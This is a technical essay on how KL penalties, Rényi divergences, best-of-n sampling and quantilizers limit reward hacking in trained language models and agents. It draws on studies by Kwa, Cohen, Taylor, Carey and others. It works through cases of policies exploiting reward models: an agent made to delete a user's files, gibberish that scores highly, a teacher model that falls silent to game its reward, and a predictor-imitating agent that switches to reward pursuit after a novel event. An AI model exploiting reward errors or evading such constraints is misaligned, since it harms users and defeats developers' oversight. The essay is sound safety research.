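In rock-paper-scissors, varying your moves keeps an opponent from exploiting you. That reason for giving varied answers doesn't strictly apply to a reward model, because no opponent chooses its errors. But training searches for answers that the reward model overrates, so some pessimism about high scores is reasonable.

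The particular errors that the KL penalty guards against are harder to justify. The adversary can lower an answer's reward by at most β ln[1/π0(y)], which is 13.8β for an answer that the base model gives one time in a million and 20.7β for one that it gives one time in a billion. The KL penalty is therefore the right hedge only if the worst plausible error grows this slowly as answers become rarer. Reward models are trained on almost no very rare answers, and nothing in that training keeps their errors on such answers this small.

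## Where a small KL divergence gives little protection

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity under the base model, so a model can have a small divergence from its base and still often do something the base almost never does. This problem is worse when the reward has extreme errors, or when the base model only imitates a person the developer trusts, since the imitation may give some probability to things that person would never do.

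### A rare act made common

Suppose a base model deletes a user's files in one answer out of a million, and the trained model does so with probability p. If the two models divide the remaining probability in the same proportions, their divergence depends only on how likely each is to delete the files:

KL = p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p0)]

where p0 is the base probability. Any other change to the model's answers would add to the divergence, so this is the least that a given p can cost. With p = 0.41, the first term is 0.41 × 12.92 = 5.30 and the second is 0.59 × (−0.53) = −0.31, for a total of 4.99. A budget of 5 nats therefore lets the model delete the files in about 41% of its answers. Five nats isn't an unusually loose limit, since Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10.

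| Total budget (nats) | Highest probability of an act the base does once in a million | Highest probability of an act the base does once in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |

Averaging the divergence over prompts can make it look even smaller. A model that always deletes the files on 1% of prompts, and matches the base model on the rest, has an average divergence of only 0.14 nats.

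The budget permits deleting the files, but the KL-regularized optimum will do so this often only if deletion's reward advantage over the other answers, Δr, is large enough. The optimum multiplies the odds of deletion by exp(Δr/β). Raising its probability from one in a million to 41% takes a factor of about 700,000, whose natural logarithm is about 13.5, so an advantage of 13.5β is enough. The probability rises sharply around this point, from 2% at 10β to 99.8% at 20β.

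With β = 0.02, one of the best coefficients in the InstructGPT paper, 13.5β is a reward difference of 0.27. On the Bradley-Terry scale, two answers differ by that much when judges prefer the better one 57% of the time. So a reward model that slightly overrates the act could make it common.

The model also has to delete the files during training before training can reinforce doing so. A model that still samples like its base would delete them about twice in 2 million answers, the number in Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments, and might not learn much from that. It could start sooner if training first made a milder version of the act common. A limit on KL divergence that lets a model turn a one-in-a-million proof into its usual answer also lets it make deleting the files its usual behaviour. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of the base distribution would do either at most once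 in 10,000 answers.

### Rewards with heavy tails

How often a reward model makes very large errors matters as well. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare under the base model. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s,

exp(st) P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Financial returns are a standard example, while normal distributions have light tails.

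Their first theorem shows that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are models with an average reward as high as we like and a divergence as small as we like. To raise the average by roughly c, we pick a high threshold t and give the answers that score above it a total probability of c/t. Each of them adds at least t to the reward when it occurs, so together they add at least c. The divergence is at most about

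(c/t) ln[1/P(X > t)]

Suppose a policy raises its mean reward by about c by giving probability c/t to outcomes whose reward X exceeds a high threshold t. This takes a KL divergence of roughly (c/t) log(1/P(X > t)), where P is the probability under the reference policy. For an exponential tail, where P(X > t) = exp(−t), the divergence is about c nats however high the threshold is. For a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so a higher threshold requires more divergence. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

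Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the new model gives such extreme answers with probability 10/t. When t is 1,000, the new model gives them 1% of the time, gains about 15 in average reward and diverges from the original by 0.15 nats. When t is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers and still gains about 15, but diverges by only 0.0003 nats.

The true reward hardly changes at such a small divergence. If it is normally distributed under the base model with standard deviation σ, the σ√(2K) bound from the previous section limits its gain to about 0.02σ. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, in which the proxy rises without limit while the true reward ends up no better than the base model's, catastrophic Goodhart. Penalizing changes in visited states, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, doesn't prevent it if the penalty still uses KL divergence.

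A heavy-tailed reward also breaks the formula for the optimum. The normalizer Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β), which is at least exp(t/β) P(r > t) for every t. By the definition above, that product has no upper limit, so Z is infinite for every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online version of the argument, points out that the objective then has no maximum, so there is no KL-regularized optimum. Even a perfect reward would have this problem if the true reward were heavy-tailed, as an investor's profits may be.

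A model with a limited answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues reply that the theory is still a good guide if the rewards follow a heavy-tailed curve up to large enough values. An optimum then exists, but it may depend mostly on the few answers with the largest errors.

The theorem shows that bad models with high scores exist, but not that training will reach one. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about a fixed cap on the divergence, or a controller that holds it at a target. Under a cap, a model that already has a high proxy score can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay under the cap by giving up some quality in its ordinary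 answers.

In the online discussion, a reader objected that training would have to sample the extreme answers to reinforce them, so developers could catch them as outliers. The post had originally described such behaviour as impossible to spot, and the reply weakened this to difficult. The remaining worry was about future training methods whose rewards people can't inspect, or models that work out how to get an extreme reward without having tried it. The objection seems strong for current training, since developers can easily search for a score thousands of times larger than the rest.

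### When the error is harmless

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the KL penalty works well. The proxy is v + x, where v is the true reward and x is the error. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp((v + x)/β), which is exp(v/β) times exp(x/β). When v and x are independent under the base model, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of v. The optimum therefore has the same expected true reward as it would if the proxy had no error and β were the same, though its KL divergence from the base model is larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, the optimum's expected true reward grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

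Independence is a strong assumption, and they doubt it holds in practice. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. But the highest scores come from answers near the average with large positive errors, so even extreme optimization yields a true reward of at most 1.

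Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's distribution on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a base model's output.

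Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The KL penalty therefore works well against this kind of gibberish, but poorly against short, simple acts, because their base probabilities may be closer to one in a million. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

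These results don't explain Gao and colleagues' falling curves, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce them. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on the true reward, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Newer models and bounded rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the problem on more recent models. They agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising a small proxy reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs. This stretches the extremes without changing which answer ranks higher. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores and used a stronger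 reward model to provide the gold reward. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its base.

The researchers compared KL with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and whose higher orders penalize large probability ratios more heavily. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. Limiting it to 5 nats would cap the probability of an act that is one-in-a-million under the reference policy at about 1.2%. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold reward generally rose and levelled off.

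In another test, an attack produced the heavy tail. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy sent raw token IDs to a reward model, without the prompt, and could search for nonsense that scored well. Under the KL penalty, the target score kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both scores rose and levelled off.

The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties. Every run used β = 1, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two models, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty. Still, the attack shows that a reward model with light tails on ordinary text can have heavy tails on the text a policy finds when it searches for errors.

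A simpler remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the Bradley-Terry probability of beating a reference answer, which always lies between 0 and 1. With this bound, Z stays finite, and an exploit used once in 100,000 answers can add at most 0.00001 to the average reward. But some true rewards are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues note. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

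Bounding the reward also doesn't stop rare acts from becoming common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02, one answer's reward can exceed another's by up to 50β, and an advantage of 13.5β is enough to raise the probability of file deletion to 41%. Keeping that probability below 41% regardless of the reward model's errors would require a β of at least 0.074.

### A predictor in place of the person

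In the discussion of base distributions, the best case for staying close to the base was when it represented a trusted person. A developer can only approximate that person with a predictor, and *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the predictor without staying close to the person.

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences don't guarantee that a third is small. Suppose the person never deletes a user's files and the predictor gives deletion a probability of one in a million. The divergence from the person to the predictor is then about a millionth of a nat, which is nearly perfect by the standard of pretraining. But the divergence from the predictor to the person is infinite, as it is from any model that ever deletes the files. A trained model allowed a divergence of 5 nats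 from the predictor could still delete them 41% of the time.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily remove these small probabilities. Cohen and colleagues study Solomonoff induction, an ideal Bayesian predictor that covers every hypothesis about the person a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−L).

Any hypothesis about the person has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until some event happens, then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward. The counterpart's program needs Δ extra bits, mainly to specify the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, so its prior weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict that data equally well. When the event first occurs, the counterparts together therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the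 total weight. If a trained model starts pursuing the reward at that point, its KL divergence from the predictor is at most Δ ln 2, or 0.69Δ nats, over everything it does afterwards.

If Δ were 20 bits, the partners' share would be about one in a million, and the switch would add at most 13.9 nats of KL divergence in total. More training data helps very little, because the bound depends on how simple the new event is. An agent's ten-millionth step, for instance, is new when it arrives and takes few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate the predictor until such an event, adding no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

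Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and a working planner would take a much longer program than the 20 bits used for illustration. A budget of 10 nats covers only about 14 bits. The theorem is more worrying for an agent that acts for long enough to have a large total budget. It also matters only if near-maximal reward is bad, but that assumption is why the developer wanted a penalty.

Cohen and colleagues don't think the problem is specific to KL divergence. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two models give to any one event, would be worse. A limit of 0.01 lets a model do something 1% of the time even if the base model never does it, whereas a finite KL divergence rules out anything to which the base model gives zero probability.

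### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They had Mixtral, an open model, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained the teacher's part by reinforcement learning with the original Mixtral as its base. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a small classifier's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

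They first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but couldn't find one that worked. Once the teacher discovered a good enough strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent that kept the teacher from learning anything. The abrupt change around 13.5β in the file-deletion example may explain why a workable penalty is hard to find. They instead built a network whose total divergence couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

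The trained teachers mostly sent empty messages. The student usually sent an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and the short turns left room for more replies. The first few empty messages used most of the teacher's KL budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns.

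GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%.

A KL limit of 10 nats allows a one-in-22,000 event to become certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the trained teacher probably diverges more from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral. That is plausible, but they couldn't measure it. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, as the theorem assumes. It does show that continuing a simple, unlikely pattern can add little to the KL divergence from a language model.

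### Total and per-token divergence

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the divergence between two models' whole answers is the expected sum of their divergences at each token. This total limits how likely a rare act can become. Training software often works with the token-level terms, which makes it easy to judge closeness by the average per token instead. Ten nats over 256 tokens is only 0.04 nats per token, but it was enough to make the teacher fall silent.

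Halving the divergence per token did not bring the teacher's share of empty responses closer to the base model's. Cohen and colleagues halved it by doubling the length of the conversations and keeping the total budget the same. The share of empty responses stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the teacher switched to silence.

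A fixed limit per token has the opposite problem, because the total grows with length. A limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over a 10,000-token answer, enough for a model to always do something that the base model does once in 10^43 answers. An average over tokens also doesn't show where the changes are. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the same decomposition to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions, and notes that at tokens where the divergence is below a chosen threshold, it is typically far below. A few large shifts can therefore account for much of the total.

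### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the base. Their candidate is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask the person what to do. Suppose one model assigns 70% to action X and 30% to Y, while another assigns 60% to X, 39% to Y and 1% to Z. The imitator then does X 60% of the time, does Y 30% of the time and asks for help the other 10%. It never does Z on its own, because the first model assigns Z a probability of zero.

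If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any model's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any limit on the first also applies to the second. Cohen and colleagues call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It rules out acts that the person would never do. The proposal fixes the imitation but not the KL penalty, since a budget of 5 nats still lets an act that the person would do once in a million times reach a probability of 41%.

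The imitator asks for help less often over time. The sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, but it could still keep asking forever at a falling rate. In a toy example, it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

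The exact method requires too much computation for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They are reluctant to recommend using a handful of separately trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit what a superhuman system achieves.

Some dependence on people seems hard to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, a learner that can make irreparable mistakes either keeps asking a mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the rate of asking and the extra risk can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a more direct rule, in which the agent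 acts alone only in situations close to ones it has already asked about.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that developers can already run. It draws a candidate answer from one of several models and tends to reject it unless enough of the others also assign it a high probability. After R rejections it gives no answer. If the developer assumes that s of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. If those models would delete the files once in a million answers, a sampler with R = 4 would do so at most four times in a million.

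In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources produced pictures with a hidden credit card number. The sampler never returned one of those pictures, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. Long texts are harder, because even harmless language models may assign very different probabilities to the same answer, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The sampler would then almost always return no answer, so for now it suits short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions better than open-ended writing.

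## Quantilizers

A probability cap keeps rare acts rare more directly, by limiting how many times likelier any answer can become than it was under the base distribution. The best-known agent with such a cap is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the answers that the base distribution might produce by their proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer whose base distribution is human behaviour as a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

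### Drawing from the top of the base

A quantilizer goes down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to q, then divides each of them by q. If the last answer would push the total past q, only the part that fits is counted. In the three-answer example with q = 0.2, C takes up 0.1 and B takes up the other 0.1, although B's base probability is 0.3. The quantilizer therefore gives B half the time, C half the time, and A never. With q = 1 it is the base model, and with q = 0.1 or less it always answers C.

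This quantilizer is 1.06 nats from the base, the same as the KL-regularized optimum with β = 0.5. Its average reward is lower, at 1.50 compared with 1.59, but it makes C only 5 times as likely as the base does, while the optimum makes C 6.6 times as likely.

The cap follows from the division by q, since no answer can end up with more than 1/q times its base probability. Now suppose each answer y has a hidden cost c(y), which is never negative and which the proxy reward leaves out. Then

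Σ π(y) c(y) ≤ Σ [π0(y)/q] c(y) = (1/q) × the base's expected cost

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the base's expected hidden cost, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The designers don't need to know which answers are costly, only that the base's expected hidden cost would still be acceptable if multiplied by 10 or 100.

### Why the quantilizer is optimal

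Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward of all agents with this guarantee. The proof first shows that an agent that meets the guarantee for every possible cost must obey the cap. If the agent made some answer y more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, we could put a cost of 1/π0(y) on y and none on the other answers. The base's expected cost would be 1 and the agent's would be more than 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. The proof then shows that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward under the cap, because it gives the top-ranked answer as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

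The theorem assumes that hidden errors only make an answer worse than its proxy reward suggests. It also assumes that the agent makes one choice, and that the designers know the average size of these errors under the base distribution but not which answers have them. Designers who know more can do better, for example by filtering out answers they recognize as harmful.

We can also describe the quantilizer as a response to an adversary, as we did with the KL-regularized optimum. This adversary can distribute hidden costs however it likes, as long as they average at most k under the base. Its most damaging choice is to put all the cost on the answer whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so an agent's worst-case reward is

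E[r] − k × max π(y)/π0(y)

The following table applies this to the three-answer example with k = 0.2.

| Agent | Average proxy reward | Largest growth factor | Guaranteed true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 1.50 | 5 | 0.50 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 1 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 0.38 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.5 | 1.59 | 6.6 | 0.27 |
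| Always C | 2.00 | 10 | 0.00 |

The adversary behind the KL penalty can lower the reward of a one-in-a-million answer by at most 13.8β, while the one behind the quantilizer can lower it by a million times k. The quantilizer's adversary seems closer to what we should fear from a reward model, because a very rare answer can be disastrous without noticeably affecting the base's average.

The best q depends on k. In this example, it is 0.4 when k is between 0.1 and 0.5. When k is below 0.1, the best agent always answers C, and when k is above 0.5, it copies the base. So the quantilizer is also a hedge against errors in the reward, and a developer with a perfect reward would have no reason to use one.

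### When hidden rewards can be good

The assumption that hidden errors are always costs is strong, because a proxy can also omit benefits. A pharmacist who checks each prescription against a patient's other drugs works more slowly, and a proxy that counts prescriptions per hour omits the benefit of checking. A quantilizer using that proxy would mostly sample from days when the pharmacist skipped the checks.

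Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without the assumption. The true reward is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden reward I, which may be positive or negative. The agent also has demonstrations, and the average hidden reward of the demonstrated behaviour is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher who forgets to mention something important will usually do it anyway. Carey found that the strategy with the best guaranteed performance depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can be.

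| Possible hidden reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | E[U] under the quantilizer − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Full optimization or pure imitation, whichever guarantees more | Highest U − c, or E[U] under the demonstrations − k |
| No limit either way | Pure imitation | E[U] under the demonstrations − k |

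The top row with c = 0 is Taylor's case. For the middle row, let A, B and C have explicit rewards of 0, 1 and 2 again, with k = 0.2 and hidden losses of at most 1. Always answering C guarantees 2 − 1 = 1, and copying the base guarantees 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The quantilizer with q = 0.4 never answers A. If B and C each have a hidden reward of −1 and A has one of +0.33, the base's average hidden reward is still −0.2, but the quantilizer earns only 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. This is less than either guarantee because the quantilizer incurs the full hidden loss without getting the full explicit reward of 2.

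Removing the floor gives the bottom row. We can then make the hidden loss on B and C as large as we like and balance it with a larger hidden gain on A, so the base's average stays at −0.2 while the quantilizer's losses grow without limit. Any strategy other than exact imitation has this problem, because it must take some action more often than the demonstrator and another less often.

According to these results, how an agent with an unreliable reward should behave depends on how much hidden harm and hidden good it could do. When someone will check a maths proof before using it, a wrong answer does little harm, so the agent should optimize fully. An assistant that manages a user's files could do great hidden harm but probably not much hidden good, which is the case quantilizers are designed for. For decisions with large, unpredictable consequences, good or bad, the only guarantee comes from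 doing exactly what a trusted person would do. These are all worst-case results, so a developer who thinks hidden rewards are unlikely to be arranged adversarially could reasonably depart from imitation even in the last case.

The KL-regularized optimum isn't the best strategy in any of the three cases, unless it coincides with one of the other strategies. It is still the best response to the adversary implied by the KL penalty.

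### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments where optimizing the explicit reward leads to bad behaviour. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the explicit reward is how far to the right it is. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay upright and move forward, but the explicit reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the game score, but a hidden reward penalizes trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely and earns points.

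The human demonstrations consisted of 901 attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 games of pinball. Carey ranked them by explicit reward and trained networks to imitate only the top fraction. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that optimized the explicit reward.

The reinforcement learning agents all exploited their rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three environments, but they didn't always beat imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while those with larger q were about as good as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

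This is nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the hidden reward has an upper limit and the guarantee applies. But Video Pinball was a poor test of the theorem. The explicit reward should have risen as q got smaller, but it showed no clear trend, so the networks probably weren't reproducing the best games. One likely reason is a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games. Mountain Car is more informative, because a smaller q did raise the explicit reward there. The quantilizers still did worse than imitation, as can happen when the hidden reward has no upper limit.

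### Quantilizers and best-of-n at the same divergence

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the base, also has a probability cap. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived its exact probabilities. Let F be the chance that one draw from the base scores no higher than y, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, the best of n draws is y with probability

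Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

This is at most n(F − F⁻), which is n times the base probability of y. The bound also follows more simply, because a method can't return an answer it hasn't drawn, and the chance of drawing y at least once in n tries is at most n π0(y).

Beirami and colleagues show that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Researchers had often treated it as the exact value. If the base model gives each of two answers half the time, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every individual answer is improbable, as with long texts.

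A quantilizer makes each answer in the top fraction q more likely by a factor of 1/q, so its divergence from the base is ln(1/q) if the cutoff doesn't split an answer. A divergence of 5 nats therefore corresponds to q = e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence when n is about 400. The table compares four restraints at 5 nats. The last column gives the average gain in standard deviations, assuming that the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base.

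| Restraint at 5 nats | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million act | Proxy reward gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 41% | 3.16 |
| Order-2 Rényi divergence | 1.2% | not calculated |
| Best-of-n, n ≈ 400 | 0.04% | 2.97 |
| Quantilizer, q ≈ 0.0067 | 0.015% | 2.80 |

Compared with the KL-regularized optimum, the quantilizer gives up about 11% of the proxy gain and lowers the highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million act by a factor of almost 3,000. If the act is deleting a user's files, an agent that faces the same request 10,000 times could still do it once or twice.

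Beirami and colleagues also compared the methods by how often their answers beat the base model's, as judged by the proxy. A method they call rewind-and-repeat draws from the base model until an answer's reward reaches a threshold, so it is in effect a quantilizer. It wins with probability 1 − q/2, while best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time. At a divergence of 5 nats, these are 99.66% and 99.75%. In the paper's examples, best-of-n comes very close to the best possible win rate for its divergence, and the quantilizer does somewhat worse. But rewind-and-repeat needs only 1/q draws on average, about 148 at 5 nats, so it raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

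The quantilizer gives up much more when good answers are very rare, because the cap applies to a one-in-a-million proof just as it does to deleting the files. It would usually give such a proof only if q were about one in a million. A q that small is reasonable if a program can check the proof, since there is then little risk of hidden harm.

### More draws

Best-of-n becomes less safe as a developer draws more samples, because it can multiply an act's probability by up to n. With n = 60,000, the largest value in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a one-in-a-million act can reach a probability of almost 6%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. In its experiments on a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.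 The paper proposes a rejection-sampling method based on the chi-squared penalty, whose performance levels off instead of falling.

A quantilizer can use more draws without loosening its cap on how much likelier an answer can become. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 answers from the base model and picks one at random from the 67 with the highest scores. An answer with base probability p appears 10,000p times on average, and each copy has at most a 1-in-67 chance of being picked, so the answer is at most about 149 times likelier than under the base. Drawing more answers while keeping the same fraction q only makes the ranking more precise.

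*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a different way of spreading the choice, in which robot-control models draw 75 candidate actions and choose among them with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Several settings raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice very widely lost most of the gain. Because the method chooses from 75 draws, it can make an action at most 75 times as likely as it was under the original model. Within that cap, it favours the very highest scores, much as the KL-regularized optimum does, whereas a quantilizer treats everything above its cutoff alike.

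*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the selection rule but lowers the scores of answers that look unusual. This works only if the method can detect unusual answers, whereas a quantilizer's cap doesn't depend on detecting them.

### Where the base and q come from

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on how trustworthy its base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems that arise because an agent is part of the world it acts in, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual suggestion is a model of what people do. But a very accurate model may put almost all its probability on one action, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If that action gets 99.9%, the remaining 0.1% might reflect flaws in the model instead of anything a person would do, and with q = 0.01, that 0.1% can make up as much as 10% of the quantilizer's choices.

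A person could deliberately act unpredictably to provide more options, but that would be hard to do well. A better reply is that quantilizers tolerate a flawed imitator much better than KL-limited agents do, provided that its errors are small compared with q. If the imitator gives a total probability of ε to things the person would never do, the quantilizer does them with probability at most ε/q. Under a KL limit, a one-in-a-million flaw can dominate the agent's behaviour.

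Some analyses use a uniform base distribution, which needs no model of people. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent visits every state of a simple world in which some states show falsely high rewards. It then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays in the one it picked. With 1% of states corrupt and rewards between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.9. The agent's average loss approaches zero as the corrupt share shrinks, because most of the states that look good are good.

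That may not hold in a richer world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base in its analysis of which decision rules tend to seek power. The worry is that if most high-scoring outcomes require the agent to keep control of resources, a random draw from them usually will too. A human base avoids this to the extent that people rarely seize control.

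Even human behaviour can be a poor base if ordinary actions have very large hidden effects, both good and bad. Suppose half of them do great harm and the other half do equally great good. These effects cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 could in the worst case choose only from the harmful half. MIRI lists this among the situations Taylor found quantilizers handle badly.

Choosing q is also difficult, because the designers may not know how much hidden harm the base causes on average. *Embedded Agency* sets q by dividing that average by the largest expected harm the designers would accept, so an average of 0.001 and a limit of 0.05 give a q of 0.02. Evidence from ordinary conduct doesn't help much in estimating the average. 10,000 tasks without a disaster show only that the disaster rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise a rate of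 3 in 10,000 to 3%.

A developer who instead tunes q by watching the proxy reward may get no warning of trouble. Suppose one base answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward, and these answers have the highest scores. The quantilizer exploits the flaw 1% of the time with q = 0.1, 10% of the time with q = 0.01, and always with q = 0.001. The proxy reward rises with each reduction in q. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, an online essay, argues that there is no principled way to set such a parameter, since the true reward may collapse at some point or hardly change, and the designers can't tell which. That seems right about subtle or delayed harms, but too pessimistic about obvious exploits when the designers can inspect a sample of the chosen answers, since they would soon notice a 10% exploit rate.

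### Many small steps

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, and it weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes every step. Suppose an agent plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that amount, and its base distribution is uniform. If it draws from the top eighth in each game separately, both numbers are above 0.875. The base produces such a pair only once in 64 times, so the agent makes these pairs 64 times as likely as they were under the base. If the agent instead ranks whole pairs and draws from the top eighth, it gets a pair that sums to at least 1.5, and no pair becomes more than 8 times as likely.

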